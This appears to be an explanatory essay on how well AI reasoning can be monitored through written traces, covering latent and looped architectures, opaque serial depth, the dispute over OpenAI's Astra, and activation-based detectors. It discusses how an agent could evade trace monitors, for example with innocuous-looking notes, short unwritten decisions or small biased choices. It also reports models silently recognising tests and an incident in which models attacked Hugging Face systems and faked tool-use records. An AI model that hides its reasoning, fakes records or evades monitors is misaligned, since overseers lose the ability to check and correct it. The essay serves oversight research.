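In November 2026, Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI reported in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that lower perplexity in the base model and some changes of architecture improved the ability of OpenAI's models to reason without a written trace.

A base model is a network that has been pretrained to predict text but not yet trained to act as an assistant. Perplexity measures how uncertain its predictions are. A perplexity of 8 means that, on average, the model is as uncertain about the next token as it would be with eight equally likely options.

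Pretraining plausibly explains the link, because it is in effect practice at answering without writing out the steps. The network has to predict each token in one forward pass, and human writing is full of results given without the steps behind them, such as the total on a bill without the addition, or the winning move in a chess column without every line the player considered. A network that predicts such tokens better must either have memorised more or be computing more in each pass.

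draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence that models with lower base perplexity do better without a chain of thought. Correlations across models can mislead, because newer models differ in many ways at once. But together with OpenAI's study and the likely mechanism, they make it reasonable to expect that better pretraining will keep raising the limit.

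Pretraining has improved quickly in recent times. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed 13 OpenAI models tested on OpenAI code that was not in their training data. The logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, then by about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times faster. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 scored similarly despite being nearly three years apart, and that the large gains began with GPT-5.3. He mentions a suspicion that the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact, but doubts it.

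If the acceleration is real, it fits both the results for Astra and OpenAI's statement that Astra's partly looped architecture contributed little. This would be worse for oversight than an architectural cause, because a developer can avoid a particular design but would not want its base models to predict text less well. Pachocki and colleagues expect models to become harder to monitor through their traces as they become more intelligent, though they call no-CoT ability an imperfect proxy for monitorability.

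### Which tasks still need writing

The table shows the percentage of questions each model answered correctly without written reasoning, as reported in *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Following a chain of look-ups | 63 | 100 |
| Causal reasoning | 44 | 100 |
| Working out what a character falsely believes (Sally-Anne) | 59 | 99 |
| Predicting test cases for code | 54 | 98 |
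| Chess puzzles | 34 | 78 |
| Logic puzzles (Puzzle Baron) | 3 | 35 |
| Sudoku | 25 | 31 |
| Crosswords | 14 | 24 |
| KenKen (a number grid with sums to satisfy) | 3 | 15 |

In the look-up test, each link depends on the one before, and Astra handled chains of ten links without an error. But ten is a small number for a network with dozens of layers, and the next step is always clear. In a sudoku or a KenKen, the solver often has to try a number, follow the consequences and go back if they lead to a contradiction. This can take many dependent steps, and the solver can't tell in advance which ones will be needed.

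Astra solves only about half of the KenKen puzzles that take a person 15 to 30 seconds, yet it solves half of the competition problems that take a person 15 minutes or more. So human time is a poor measure of how many consecutive steps a problem contains. Someone working on a competition problem may spend ten minutes trying to remember a useful theorem and doing arithmetic by hand, while a network can perhaps recall the theorem at once and do much of the arithmetic in parallel. A KenKen requires little recall, and a person spends most of the time on deductions that depend on each other.

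The same problem affects the longest horizons. One of Astra's longest, over an hour, comes from a test of spotting sabotage in a record of another agent's actions. A person presumably spends much of that time reading, while a model takes in the whole record in parallel.

This matters for the necessity argument, which is about consecutive steps rather than minutes. The argument's third step still holds for Astra, and tasks that involve a lot of trial and error seem to exceed quite soon what one pass can do. Designing an attack on an unfamiliar computer network is probably such a task, because the attacker has to form guesses, test them and revise the plan. But a planner who knows a standard method may need few new deductions. A model with vast knowledge of past attacks might recall most of a plan that a person would have to work out, just as it recalls the theorem.

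Ward and colleagues thought three minutes might be enough for a model to decide whether to comply with an instruction, or whether a situation looks like a test. They doubted it was enough for a model to decide to collude with copies of itself, or to behave well in training in order to keep its own goals. They expected 25 minutes to allow "much more subversion". By their scale, Astra may be where they expected models to be in 2030.

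Commenters on the Astra estimate disagreed about how bad this is. One thought four minutes was enough for a person to consider whether to escape and which harmless-looking actions would help find a way out. Another replied that 15 to 60 minutes is too little for real long-term planning or for evading good monitors if AI companies are competent, which the commenter doubted. The puzzle results suggest that the horizon isn't planning time, although both commenters treat it that way. They also suggest that Astra's unwritten planning might be excellent where it can rely on familiar patterns but poor where it has to search.

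The necessity argument certainly applies to fewer tasks than it used to. Many tasks that once required a model to write out its reasoning no longer do, such as most of the causal reasoning problems that GPT-5.5 got wrong. For these tasks, a monitor that reads traces must now rely on the model's propensity to write.

### Whether short unwritten steps add up

An agent on a long job has many chances to reason without writing. One commenter pointed out that Astra can repeat its unwritten reasoning any number of times. If an agent calls the model 200 times and each call allows the equivalent of 20 minutes of unwritten work, the total is nearly 67 hours.

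This sum is misleading because the steps don't automatically build on each other. Like the toy model writing dots, the agent can't build on a late result that it hasn't written down. It is in a similar position to 200 people who each get 20 minutes and a log of what the others wrote and did. Each person has to start from the log and can't continue anyone else's unwritten reasoning.

Each pass runs the same model, so it tends to reach similar conclusions when given a similar log. An intention can therefore persist through a long job without appearing anywhere in the text. But the model can't reason more deeply this way, because each pass only repeats the same first deductions.

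However, an agent can complete a long project without writing out its reasoning if each step leaves a visible result and the right next move is clear enough from that result. A chess player who can't take notes can still win a game of 40 moves, because the board stores the result of every earlier move. Similarly, when an agent edits a file, creates an account or runs a search, the log contains the result at the next call, and the agent can choose its next action from there.

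Models can also benefit from writing notes that look ordinary. OpenAI suggested that the risk of Astra evading its monitors might be largely limited to harmful tasks that need no chain of thought. *astra is hard to monitor* objects that someone plotting a revolution would find a notebook useful even if the secret police read it, because it can hold train times and the price of eggs. Similarly, an agent could write down a list of servers, their software versions and their backup schedules, which a legitimate maintenance job might also require. The agent would only have to avoid writing down its decision about what to use them for, and that decision may be short.

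Errors limit how many unwritten steps a model can chain together. If a plan has ten such steps, each with an 80% chance of success, and one mistake ruins it, the plan succeeds about 11% of the time. If the steps are hard enough that the model succeeds at each only half the time, the plan succeeds about one time in a thousand. An agent that can see its mistakes and try again will do much better, but the failed attempts then appear in the record of its actions. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) notes that monitors typically review actions as well as reasoning, so a project that uses the outside world as its memory leaves evidence they can find, even if no single action looks suspicious.

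Some harms need no accumulated plan. Suppose an agent screens 200 job applications and slightly favours one group each time. Each decision is easy and independent of the others, and the model needs no memory to be consistent because the same weights make every decision. The unwritten steps add up to a large effect on who gets hired, although the reasoning never gets longer. The necessity argument offers no protection here, even for a model with a horizon of a few seconds.

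## Models built to reason in hidden states

An ordinary transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it must output a token before it can continue a longer computation. Researchers have found two main ways around this limit. In a latent chain of thought, the model passes its activations forward instead of written tokens. In recurrent depth, it runs the same layers several times before choosing each token. Both methods allow more consecutive steps of computation between readable tokens.

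### Feeding back a vector instead of a word

The toy model doing the reversed sums could continue past 45 only by writing a result down, where anyone could read it. A model with a latent chain of thought sends the vector from its top layer back to the first layer as the next input. The vector can represent 45, so the model can continue the sum without writing a number down.

Meta's Coconut (2024) is the best-known design of this kind. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026), in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, describe how such models answer a question:

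1. The model processes the question in the ordinary way, followed by a marker that opens the hidden reasoning.
2. At each hidden step, it chooses no token. The top layer's vector, sometimes slightly transformed, becomes the next input.
3. After a number of these steps, a closing marker returns the model to ordinary writing, and it gives its answer.

A vector can hold far more information than a token. One model that Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe has a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens, so choosing one conveys about 17 bits. Its vectors contain 2,048 numbers, or 32,768 bits at 16 bits per number. No network uses all of that capacity, but a vector could carry several unfinished results at once, whereas choosing a token commits the model to one.

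Training is difficult because there are no examples of good hidden steps to imitate. Two later methods, CODI and SIM-CoT, use written solutions instead. CODI trains one network in two roles. As the teacher, it writes out its reasoning and then the answer. As the student, it answers after hidden steps alone. Training also pulls the student's activations just before the answer towards the teacher's at the same point. SIM-CoT adds a decoder, a separate network trained to reconstruct each written step from the corresponding hidden vector. Each vector therefore has to encode a particular step, which CODI doesn't require, and the decoder can later translate the vectors into text.

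Hidden reasoning needs fewer steps than written reasoning, so it takes less computation, but it is somewhat less accurate. Ferreira and colleagues tested a model with a billion parameters (adjustable weights) on school mathematics problems. It got 61.9% right when it wrote out its steps and 25.5% when it answered immediately. Two hidden-reasoning methods, CODI and SIM-CoT, scored 55.5% and 56.1%, so each achieved more than four fifths of the improvement that came from writing out the steps.

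A model can also combine written reasoning with reasoning in hidden states. The full-bandwidth transformer, a design from August 2026, writes ordinary tokens but also mixes the top layer's vector from the previous step into each new input. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka reports that a small model built this way wrote shorter reasoning on a set of mathematics problems without losing accuracy, although the shortening disappeared after instruction tuning. An overseer could still read the model's written reasoning, but information could also pass from late layers back to early ones without appearing in the text.

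### Running the same layers again

Recurrent depth is a smaller change. Raschka explains it with Nanbeige4.2-3B, an open model from July 2026 that has 22 transformer blocks, or layers. The vector for a token passes through blocks 1 to 22, then through all of them again. The model chooses the next token only after the second pass. That makes 44 block applications with 22 sets of weights. The 23rd application uses the weights of block 1, but its input has already been through the whole stack once, so it produces a different result.

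If the toy model ran its three layers twice, it could do six lines of a sum in one pass. It could then finish the five-line sum without writing anything, but it would still have to write out some lines of a ten-line sum.

A looped model finishes its loops before each token, so it can write out as much reasoning as any other model. The loops add steps between tokens that don't appear in the text. Kahn wrote that a looped model's only natural-language output is its final answer, but that describes a model with a fully latent chain of thought.

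Developers like looping because it saves memory. Nanbeige's model stores about half as many block weights as one with 44 different blocks but does about as much computation. Kahn cites studies in which looped models matched standard ones with 50% to 90% less computing power. A September 2026 study that Raschka describes estimated a smaller saving, 6.8% to 18% of training compute, when it compared looped and ordinary models with about the same computation per token, number of parameters and memory for stored keys and values.

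The number of loops is easy to raise. ByteDance's Ouro-Thinking runs 48 blocks four times, for 192 block applications. A research model from 2025 has two opening blocks, four shared blocks and two closing blocks, and its operator can choose 8, 32 or 64 loops for the shared ones. At 64 loops, the model's eight blocks are applied a total of 260 times per token. Its performance on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, largely levelled off after about eight loops, while mathematics and programming benefited from more.

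One variant that deserves more attention from overseers lets both passes share a single store of keys and values. Nanbeige's researchers tried it, but the model did worse, so they released the version with separate stores. With a shared store, the early layers at one token could read what the late layers had computed at the previous token. The next pass could then read the toy model's 45 even if the model had written only a dot. According to *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026), the number of consecutive hidden steps in such a design would grow in proportion to the number of tokens.

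### Measuring the longest unreadable run

Counting layers is a rough way to compare these designs, because engineers disagree about what a layer is. Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind borrowed a stricter measure from complexity theory. They treat the computation as a circuit of simple operations that each combine at most two numbers, and mark the points where a person could read what passes through, such as written tokens. The opaque serial depth is the length of the longest path between two readable points in the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes the same function.

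Operations that can happen at the same time count as one step. Adding 2,048 numbers in pairs therefore takes 11 steps, since each step halves how many numbers are left. By this measure, widening a network makes it only slightly deeper, while doubling its layers doubles its depth.

For a standard transformer with L layers, vectors of d numbers and a text of S tokens, Sheffield and colleagues give the approximation

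depth ≈ L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17)

with both logarithms rounded up. Take an imaginary model with 22 layers, vectors of 2,048 numbers and a text of 131,072 tokens. Each layer contributes 44 + 17 + 17 = 78, so the model's depth is 22 × 78 = 1,716. The same blocks give very different results in other arrangements:

| Arrangement | Block applications between readable tokens | Opaque serial depth |
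|---|---|---|
| 22 blocks, run once | 22 | 1,716 |
| 22 blocks, run once, with 1,000 tokens of written reasoning | 22 | 1,716 |
| 22 blocks, run twice | 44 | 3,432 |
| 44 different blocks, run once | 44 | 3,432 |
| 22 blocks, with 1,000 steps of latent reasoning | 22,000 | 1,716,000 |

A model that writes 1,000 tokens does as many consecutive steps as one that takes 1,000 latent steps, but a person can read every token. Running the blocks twice makes a model as deep as an ordinary model with twice as many blocks. The latent model in the last row is small, but its depth is about 100 times 17,000, the maximum that Sheffield and colleagues give for open models with a written chain of thought. They found that depth in open models has grown slowly in recent years, because developers added steps through longer written reasoning.

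If a system can store activations and read them back in a later request, the depth of its hidden computation has no fixed limit. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that each request can then continue the computation of the one before, so the total depth depends on how often the system runs, not on the size of the network.

The measure depends heavily on what counts as readable. Google DeepMind's DiffusionGemma drafts a passage and refines it over as many as 48 steps, passing hidden vectors between steps along with the words. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) calculates that DiffusionGemma is 28.6 times as deep as the corresponding ordinary Gemma model if those vectors are unreadable, but only 1.1 times as deep if they are readable. The model usually stops after 12 to 16 steps, which cuts the larger figure to about a third. The Google DeepMind researchers argue that they can often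 work out what the vectors represent. Sheffield and colleagues doubt that such methods will fully replace a written trace, and expect them to work less well on larger models.

Sheffield and colleagues try to settle which outputs count as readable with a rule about training. Outputs qualify if the model first learned to produce them by imitating material people can understand, and developers have not since added new kinds of output or changed the model to treat the outputs as some other type of data. An advantage of this rule is that a company can apply it before training a model. But a trace still counts as readable if ordinary training later turns it into gibberish, so low depth doesn't guarantee a useful trace.

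High depth does not show that a model uses it, since most of a network's layers may contribute little. The published figures are upper bounds, and they vary with the basic operations the researchers allow. Ratios calculated by the same method are more informative than the raw numbers. A ratio of 1,000 should worry an overseer whatever the details, but a ratio of two needs other evidence, such as tests of what the model can do without writing out its reasoning.

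### The dispute over Astra

On 1 September 2026, two days before OpenAI released Astra, the technology publication The Information reported that the model used recurrent depth, citing a person with knowledge of Astra's development. According to the passages quoted in *astra is hard to monitor*, the technique had improved the model's performance but would make Astra and models like it reveal less of their thinking. The Information added that this wasn't necessarily a significant problem in Astra.

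OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied within hours. He called the reporting confused and said that the depth of computation in OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". He also wrote that chain-of-thought monitoring was becoming more fragile, but for reasons that didn't depend on architecture.

It is less clear whether OpenAI confirmed the looping. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI ‘Thinks’* observed that Pachocki had not denied it. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* reported that OpenAI disputed the story and said it had not intended Astra to write out its reasoning less often. But Kahn reported that OpenAI researchers defended the company by saying it had limited its use of looping, and OpenAI claimed that Astra's partly looped architecture contributed little to its unwritten reasoning. Both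 statements imply that OpenAI used some looping. So Astra very probably loops some of its layers, but outsiders don't know which ones or how many times.

Pachocki's factor of two rules out anything like the latent model in the table. It does not rule out a moderate increase over OpenAI's previous model, because GPT-4 is old and its successors may have been shallower. If the previous model had two thirds of GPT-4's depth and Astra has twice GPT-4's depth, Astra is three times as deep as the model it replaced. Sheffield and colleagues consider an increase of two or three times possible. Even a doubling would take years at the pace of ordinary models.

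Raschka thinks it highly likely that Astra uses looping but doubts that this explains the loss of readable reasoning. Raschka points out that reusing layers adds hidden computation before each token just as adding ordinary layers does, so a larger model would have the same effect. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna uses about 80% more tokens than the larger GPT-5.6 Sol to reach similar performance, yet few people conclude that Sol is much harder to understand. On this view, Astra's traces are short because a more capable model makes fewer mistakes and has less backtracking to write down.

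OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) partly supports this. It attributes most of the decline in monitorability to shorter and less informative traces, and in several tests the gap between Astra and Sol largely closes when the traces are equally long. It doesn't in two others, one involving destructive actions and the other health questions in which the prompt includes a patient's opinion. Efficiency alone doesn't explain why, in both tests, the opinion or other added material changed Astra's answers while the reasons in the trace looked independent of it.

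Raschka also argues that looping would be a valid concern only if it led models to present misleading traces more often. That standard addresses faithfulness but not coverage, which is how much of the reasoning the trace includes. An overseer loses information when a model leaves steps out of its trace, whether because it has more loops, more layers or better training. Raschka's comparison with larger models is sound, but it means larger models have a coverage problem too.

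*astra is hard to monitor* argues the opposite. It claims that Astra's decline is too steep for greater capability alone to explain, since Astra falls well below the trend for earlier models, and that OpenAI's assurances about looping don't explain the rest. But the rest of the decline could have many causes, including changes to the training data or accidental pressure on the trace during training, so it is weak evidence for looping in particular. OpenAI could test whether looping contributed by training two otherwise similar models, one with loops and one without. Until it publishes a comparison like this, the best reading of the evidence is that looping contributed modestly at most.

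### Why critics objected anyway

Many critics worried more about what might follow Astra than about Astra itself, because developers can increase the amount of looping. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, warned that OpenAI could now increase the recurrence enormously, which would destroy the value of monitoring. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Pachocki that other companies might go further even if OpenAI didn't. Steven Adler, another former employee, said that if the report was true, OpenAI would be breaking one of the industry's few red lines.

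Ryan Greenblatt wrote that the reported architecture "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". His argument drew on an investigation of a July 2026 incident in which several OpenAI models attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without anyone telling them to. The outside investigators, including Greenblatt, relied heavily on the models' written reasoning to work out what had happened. The models had faked some records of their tool use. Greenblatt argued that, with extensive hidden reasoning, they could have planned an elaborate false story without leaving the plan in their traces.

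This is a strong argument against models that reason mostly in activations, and some critics accepted that Astra isn't one. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project first said the news would be very bad if true. After Pachocki's statement, he called the small increase in depth great news but still urged companies not to go further. One commentator said from the start that looped models only allow more work in each forward pass, and that worry would be warranted once a model ran the equivalent of 100 passes before each token.

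OpenAI's own researchers expressed similar fears about the future. Tomek Korbak wrote that the day a leading company trains a large recurrent language model would be one of the darkest of the current AI era, and that it had not yet come. The two sides largely agreed about what would be dangerous, but disagreed about whether a company that had started looping would stop at a safe depth while competitors gained from going deeper, and whether outsiders would know if it didn't.

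Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) is an attempt to let outsiders know. It asks AI companies for three things:

- They would report the opaque serial depth of all their general-purpose models at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier, including internal prototypes, and outside evaluators would verify the figures.
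- They would share their evidence about how architecture and training affect monitorability, let outside experts check it, and repeat this every six months or so.
- They would publish a policy saying which architectures they consider risky, what evidence would show that such an architecture is acceptable, and how they weigh performance against monitorability.

The evaluators wouldn't need to see the architecture. Redwood Research thinks it could be enough to interview employees and give staff a way to report false statements. It also suggests expressing depth as a multiple of an open model's depth. That would fix the main weakness of Pachocki's statement, which is that it compares two secret numbers.

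Depth figures would make it hard to hide a large move towards latent reasoning, but would not reveal some other changes. Redwood Research notes that agents could share parts of their stored keys and values, which might allow a lot of hidden communication while adding little depth. It therefore asks companies to describe how their agents communicate and to run stress tests, in which researchers push or train a model to misbehave without revealing it in the trace. These tests matter more than depth figures for a model like Astra, where the increase in depth is small and the loss of monitorability is already measurable.

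### Detecting what a model leaves unwritten

If developers adopt latent reasoning, overseers will have to look for misbehaviour in something other than text. Ferreira and colleagues tested how much overseers would lose. They compared four versions of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small open model, on school mathematics problems and common-sense questions. One version answered immediately, one wrote out its reasoning, and the other two reasoned in hidden vectors using the CODI and SIM-CoT methods.

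The monitor had to detect when a model relied on a hint. The researchers added a sentence in which the user suggested an answer, and counted the model as relying on it only if the model gave that answer with the hint and a different one without it. They used correct answers as hints because these models rarely reach a given wrong answer on their own, so a monitor could have caught nearly every case of reliance on a wrong hint by checking whether the model repeated it.

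The original models were poorly suited to the experiment. CODI's accuracy in mathematics fell from 55.5% to 30.7% when the prompt contained the correct answer. The researchers therefore trained all four versions to exploit hints, and saved copies during training that did this to different degrees. By the end, every version scored above 90% with a hint, while accuracy without one was about the same as before the training.

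Each monitor had to judge from the hinted run alone. Text monitors read the model's written output. For the latent models, they could also read a translation of the hidden vectors from either SIM-CoT's decoder or the logit lens, the kind of final-layer translation that Brauer and colleagues applied to filler. Activation probes, which are classifiers, mainly used activations at the answer.

The scores are AUROC values, which give the chance that a monitor rates a random case of hint reliance as more suspicious than a random innocent case. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect monitor scores 1. The table shows averages on the kind of question the monitors had trained on. Each is Ferreira and colleagues' average on new questions minus the change they report.

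| How the model reasons | Maths: text monitor | Maths: probe | Common sense: text monitor | Common sense: probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate answer | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.71 | 0.94 |
| Written steps | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| CODI, text from logit lens | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.91 |
| SIM-CoT, text from logit lens | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.78 |

In mathematics, detection changed little with whether the model had written its reasoning. On the common-sense questions, the text monitor did worst with the model that wrote its steps, and probes usually did much better than the text monitor. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that detection depended more on the task and on access to the model's internals than on the form of the reasoning.

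The written traces explain much of the difference between tasks. Mathematics traces tend to reveal when the model relied on the user's hint. For example, the model might calculate 1,200 / 20 = 60 and then answer 50 because the user had suggested 50. When the model relied on the hint, its answer contradicted the last calculated step 79% of the time, compared with 4% otherwise. Common-sense reasoning is looser, so the model could write a plausible case for whatever the user had suggested. In common-sense tasks, the chosen answer was missing from the reasoning in 26% of hint-reliant cases and 7% of others. To test this explanation, the researchers created mismatches by replacing the reasoning in hint-reliant cases with reasoning from unrelated questions. This raised the text monitor's score from 0.68 to 0.82.

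SIM-CoT's extra supervision didn't make it easier to monitor. On common-sense questions, the decoder meant to translate its hidden vectors into text produced the same uninformative phrase beginning with "People" for every vector. An overseer who had never compared the decoder's output with anything else might not notice the failure.

The probes were also less reliable on unfamiliar questions. They still scored between 0.85 and 0.91 on a different set of mathematics problems. On a different set of social common-sense questions, the probe for CODI fell to 0.74 and the one for SIM-CoT to 0.53, barely better than guessing, while the probe for the model that wrote its steps fell only to 0.76. Latent reasoning therefore made the probes less reliable on common-sense questions, but only when the questions were unfamiliar.

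These results can't show that large latent models would be safe to deploy. The model has a billion parameters and solves problems that take a few short steps, far fewer than the 1,000 in the depth calculation. The researchers trained the model to rely on hints, and trained the probes on labelled examples of exactly that behaviour. A company worried about an unfamiliar kind of sabotage wouldn't have such examples. The study also didn't include looped models or models under training pressure to evade a probe. It does show that a behaviour can remain detectable after the reasoning behind it leaves the text. Detecting it this way requires access to the activations, which a customer who can read only the output doesn't have.

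### Room for undirected computation

All the behaviour Ferreira and colleagues detected was directed computation that the model didn't write down, like the intermediate values Brauer and colleagues found in filler dots. A model that copies a hint is using it to answer the question, and in mathematics the translated vectors often contained numbers from the required calculation.

Extra depth does leave room for unrelated computation. Nanbeige's model sends every token through all 44 block applications, however easy the next token is to predict. When the next token is an obvious comma, much of that computation is probably unnecessary. The later applications might leave the vector almost unchanged, refine a prediction that is already good enough, or compute something unrelated to the prediction. The levelling-off on HellaSwag fits all three, because accuracy measures only what the extra loops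 contribute to the answer.

The 2025 research model can stop looping on a token once two successive rounds give nearly the same prediction. This saves computation and leaves less room for unrelated work. But other information in the vector may still be changing when the prediction is stable, so the rule could also cut off work that would have affected a later token.

The way latent models are trained gives some reason to expect that they do little computation unrelated to their task. Developers adjust the hidden steps to improve the final answer, and unrelated content doesn't improve it. But if the vector has spare capacity, unrelated content doesn't make the answer worse either, so training would do little to remove it from a model with many more steps than its tasks require.

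The common-sense questions provide the closest thing to a positive case. Ferreira and colleagues cite earlier work in which models answered these questions just as accurately when researchers removed the hidden steps at run time. The task evidently didn't need those steps, so they fit part of the definition of undirected computation. But an unnecessary step need not be about anything, and the translations of these vectors were mostly unreadable fragments or the repeated "People" phrase. A failed translation isn't evidence that the model's computation wandered, just as a blank answer to a thought probe isn't evidence that a person was daydreaming.

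Latent models would be convenient for a proper test of undirected computation. An investigator could, for example, put an unrelated chess position in the prompt, then check whether the hidden steps contain moves that the prompt doesn't, and whether more such moves appear as the number of steps increases. Because each hidden step is a separate vector, the investigator could also delete one and see whether the answer changes.

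## Thinking about one thing while writing another

Anthropic has run a similar test on ordinary models, using a single unrelated word instead of a chess position. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey told models to copy a sentence while thinking about something else, such as aquariums. Lindsey wanted to know whether aquariums would be represented in their activations.

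### Aquariums in the activations

To detect the word in the model's activations, Lindsey recorded them when the model was about to talk about aquariums and subtracted its typical activations for other topics, which gave an "aquarium" vector. Lindsey then measured the cosine similarity between this vector and the activations at each token of the copied sentence. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and close to 0 when they are unrelated. Vectors for unrelated words served as a baseline.

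The study covered nine Claude models, from Claude 3 Haiku to Claude Opus 4.1. All of them represented the word more strongly when told to think about it than when told not to, though it was above the baseline in both cases. Opus 4.1 represented the word strongly about two thirds of the way through its layers, on some tokens more than others. Promising a reward for thinking about the word worked about as well as ordering the model to do it. When control prompts put the word in other positive or negative phrases, the gap between the two shrank or disappeared. So the models were responding to the instruction, not just to the tone of the phrase around the word.

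In Opus 4 and 4.1, the word's representation faded to the baseline by the last layer, which determines the next token. Lindsey concludes that the word had effectively no influence on what these models wrote. That is reasonable for the token the model was writing, but the model can use keys and values stored in the middle layers when it writes later tokens, so the word could still have influenced those. Measuring similarity can't rule this out. Lindsey also cautions that the experiment used few prompts and that the vectors may carry meanings besides the intended one.

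### Words a model is ready to say

Anthropic researchers repeated the copying task with a different instrument in July 2026. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which lists the words that an activation makes a model more likely to say, either now or later. The researchers calculate how a small change to the activation at one layer would alter the final layer, at that token and at every later one. They average this over 1,000 texts to separate the activation's general tendency from its role in any one text. For layer ℓ, the average is a matrix

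J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

where h is an activation vector, t is the position of the change and t′ is any position from t onwards. Multiplying an activation by this matrix and then translating the result as the model's last layer would gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. The logit lens leaves out the matrix, so its translations are often unreadable in earlier layers.

In one trial, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". In the middle of "crookedly", the lens's top word in many layers was "orange", and words such as "thinking" and "imagery" also appeared. The top word switched to the rest of "crookedly" only in the last few layers. In another trial, the model had to work out 3² − 2 while copying the same sentence. The lens showed "nine" and then, in later layers, "seven".

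Over many trials, the target word almost never appeared when the prompt gave no instruction about it. It appeared in a substantial fraction of trials when the model was told to think about it, and more often in larger models. Telling the model to ignore the word sometimes made it appear too, much as people told not to think of a white bear tend to think of one. Merely mentioning the word could prime it almost as strongly as telling the model to focus on it. This weakens the idea that models deliberately hold a thought in mind, although it doesn't explain how a model can do a sum while copying.

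The researchers asked for all of this content, so it was part of the task and not spontaneous. The near-zero result without an instruction is only weak evidence that models' activations stay on task, because the researchers checked for one particular word. This is like using thought probes to ask people only whether they were thinking about oranges, instead of asking what they were thinking about.

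Models can sometimes report such content. Lindsey added the vector for a concept to a model's activations, told the model that this might have happened and asked whether it noticed anything. With the best settings, Opus 4 and 4.1 noticed and named the concept about 20% of the time. In 100 trials without an injection, no standard Claude model reported one. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, by Macar, Yang and colleagues, also found moderate detection rates and no false alarms in open-weight models. It reports that the ability was absent in base models and emerged during later training.

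Models' explanations of why they wrote something are less trustworthy. When Lindsey put the word "bread" into Opus 4.1's reply where it made no sense, the model called it an accident. When Lindsey also added the vector for "bread" to the activations before that point, the model said it had meant to write the word and made up a reason, much like the shoppers who explained their choice of stockings.

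### Turning activations into sentences

Looking for spontaneous content requires a tool that can describe an activation without being told what to look for. The J-lens can do this, but each entry is a single token, so it can't express a thought like "this scenario seems designed to tempt me". Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a tool that writes whole sentences. It uses three copies of the same language model:

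1. The target model processes a text, and the researchers record one of its activations.
2. The verbaliser receives this activation and writes a description in English.
3. The reconstructor reads only the description and tries to recreate the activation.

Training rewards the verbaliser when the recreated activation is close to the original. Nobody has to know what the activation means, but the reward doesn't require the description to be true or even readable. To get training started, the researchers teach the verbaliser to produce summaries of the preceding text, using examples written by Claude.

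Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports results from using the tool in safety tests of recent Claude models. In a test of whether Claude takes destructive actions while coding, such as deleting important files, the tool's descriptions showed signs that Claude recognised it was being tested 16% of the time, although Claude never wrote this. The figure was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a popular set of programming problems, and below 1% on real conversations from users who had agreed to share them.

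These figures depend on the accuracy of the descriptions, some of which are wrong. According to one description, the text contained "Wearing my white jacket", but it didn't. An overseer can catch that mistake by reading the text, but has no text to check when a description includes a suspicion the model never had. Anthropic therefore looks for themes that recur across descriptions and tries to confirm them by other methods.

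A high reconstruction score doesn't show that a description explains an activation. The description may only identify it, as a shelf mark identifies a library book without summarising its plot. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites an earlier tool by Chalnev whose descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but simple linear probes still classified the same activations better than the tool did.

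Another worry is text inversion, in which the verbaliser infers what the target model was reading and comments on that text. If the prompt looks like a test, a verbaliser could write "this seems like a test" whether or not the target model had registered that. The verbaliser's initial training on summaries makes this behaviour easy to learn.

Researchers can test verbalisers on models whose hidden content is known. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) used twelve models trained to hint at a secret word (moon, ship or snow) without saying it. The verbalisers' descriptions named the word at 14% to 27% of positions, even though each verbaliser had been trained only on activations from the original model. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, subtracted the original model's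 activations from those of similar word-hiding models and recovered the secret word for most of them. These results show that verbalisers can find content that is missing from the text, though a good reader might also guess "moon" from enough hints.

In a harder test, an automated auditor had to discover the hidden motive of a model that researchers had trained to misbehave. According to Anthropic, when the auditor had no access to the training data, the descriptions raised its success rate from less than 3% to between 12% and 15%, but it still failed most of the time.

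The evidence on test awareness is better than these figures suggest. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), a critique of the method, accepts that measured awareness changes as expected when researchers make prompts more realistic or push the model's activations towards or away from awareness. It concludes that some internal state tracks the difference between tests and real use. But that state could contain less than the English sentence suggests. A network trained on a lot of code may classify a problem as benchmark-like, just as it classifies a paragraph as legal or medical, without using that classification any further.

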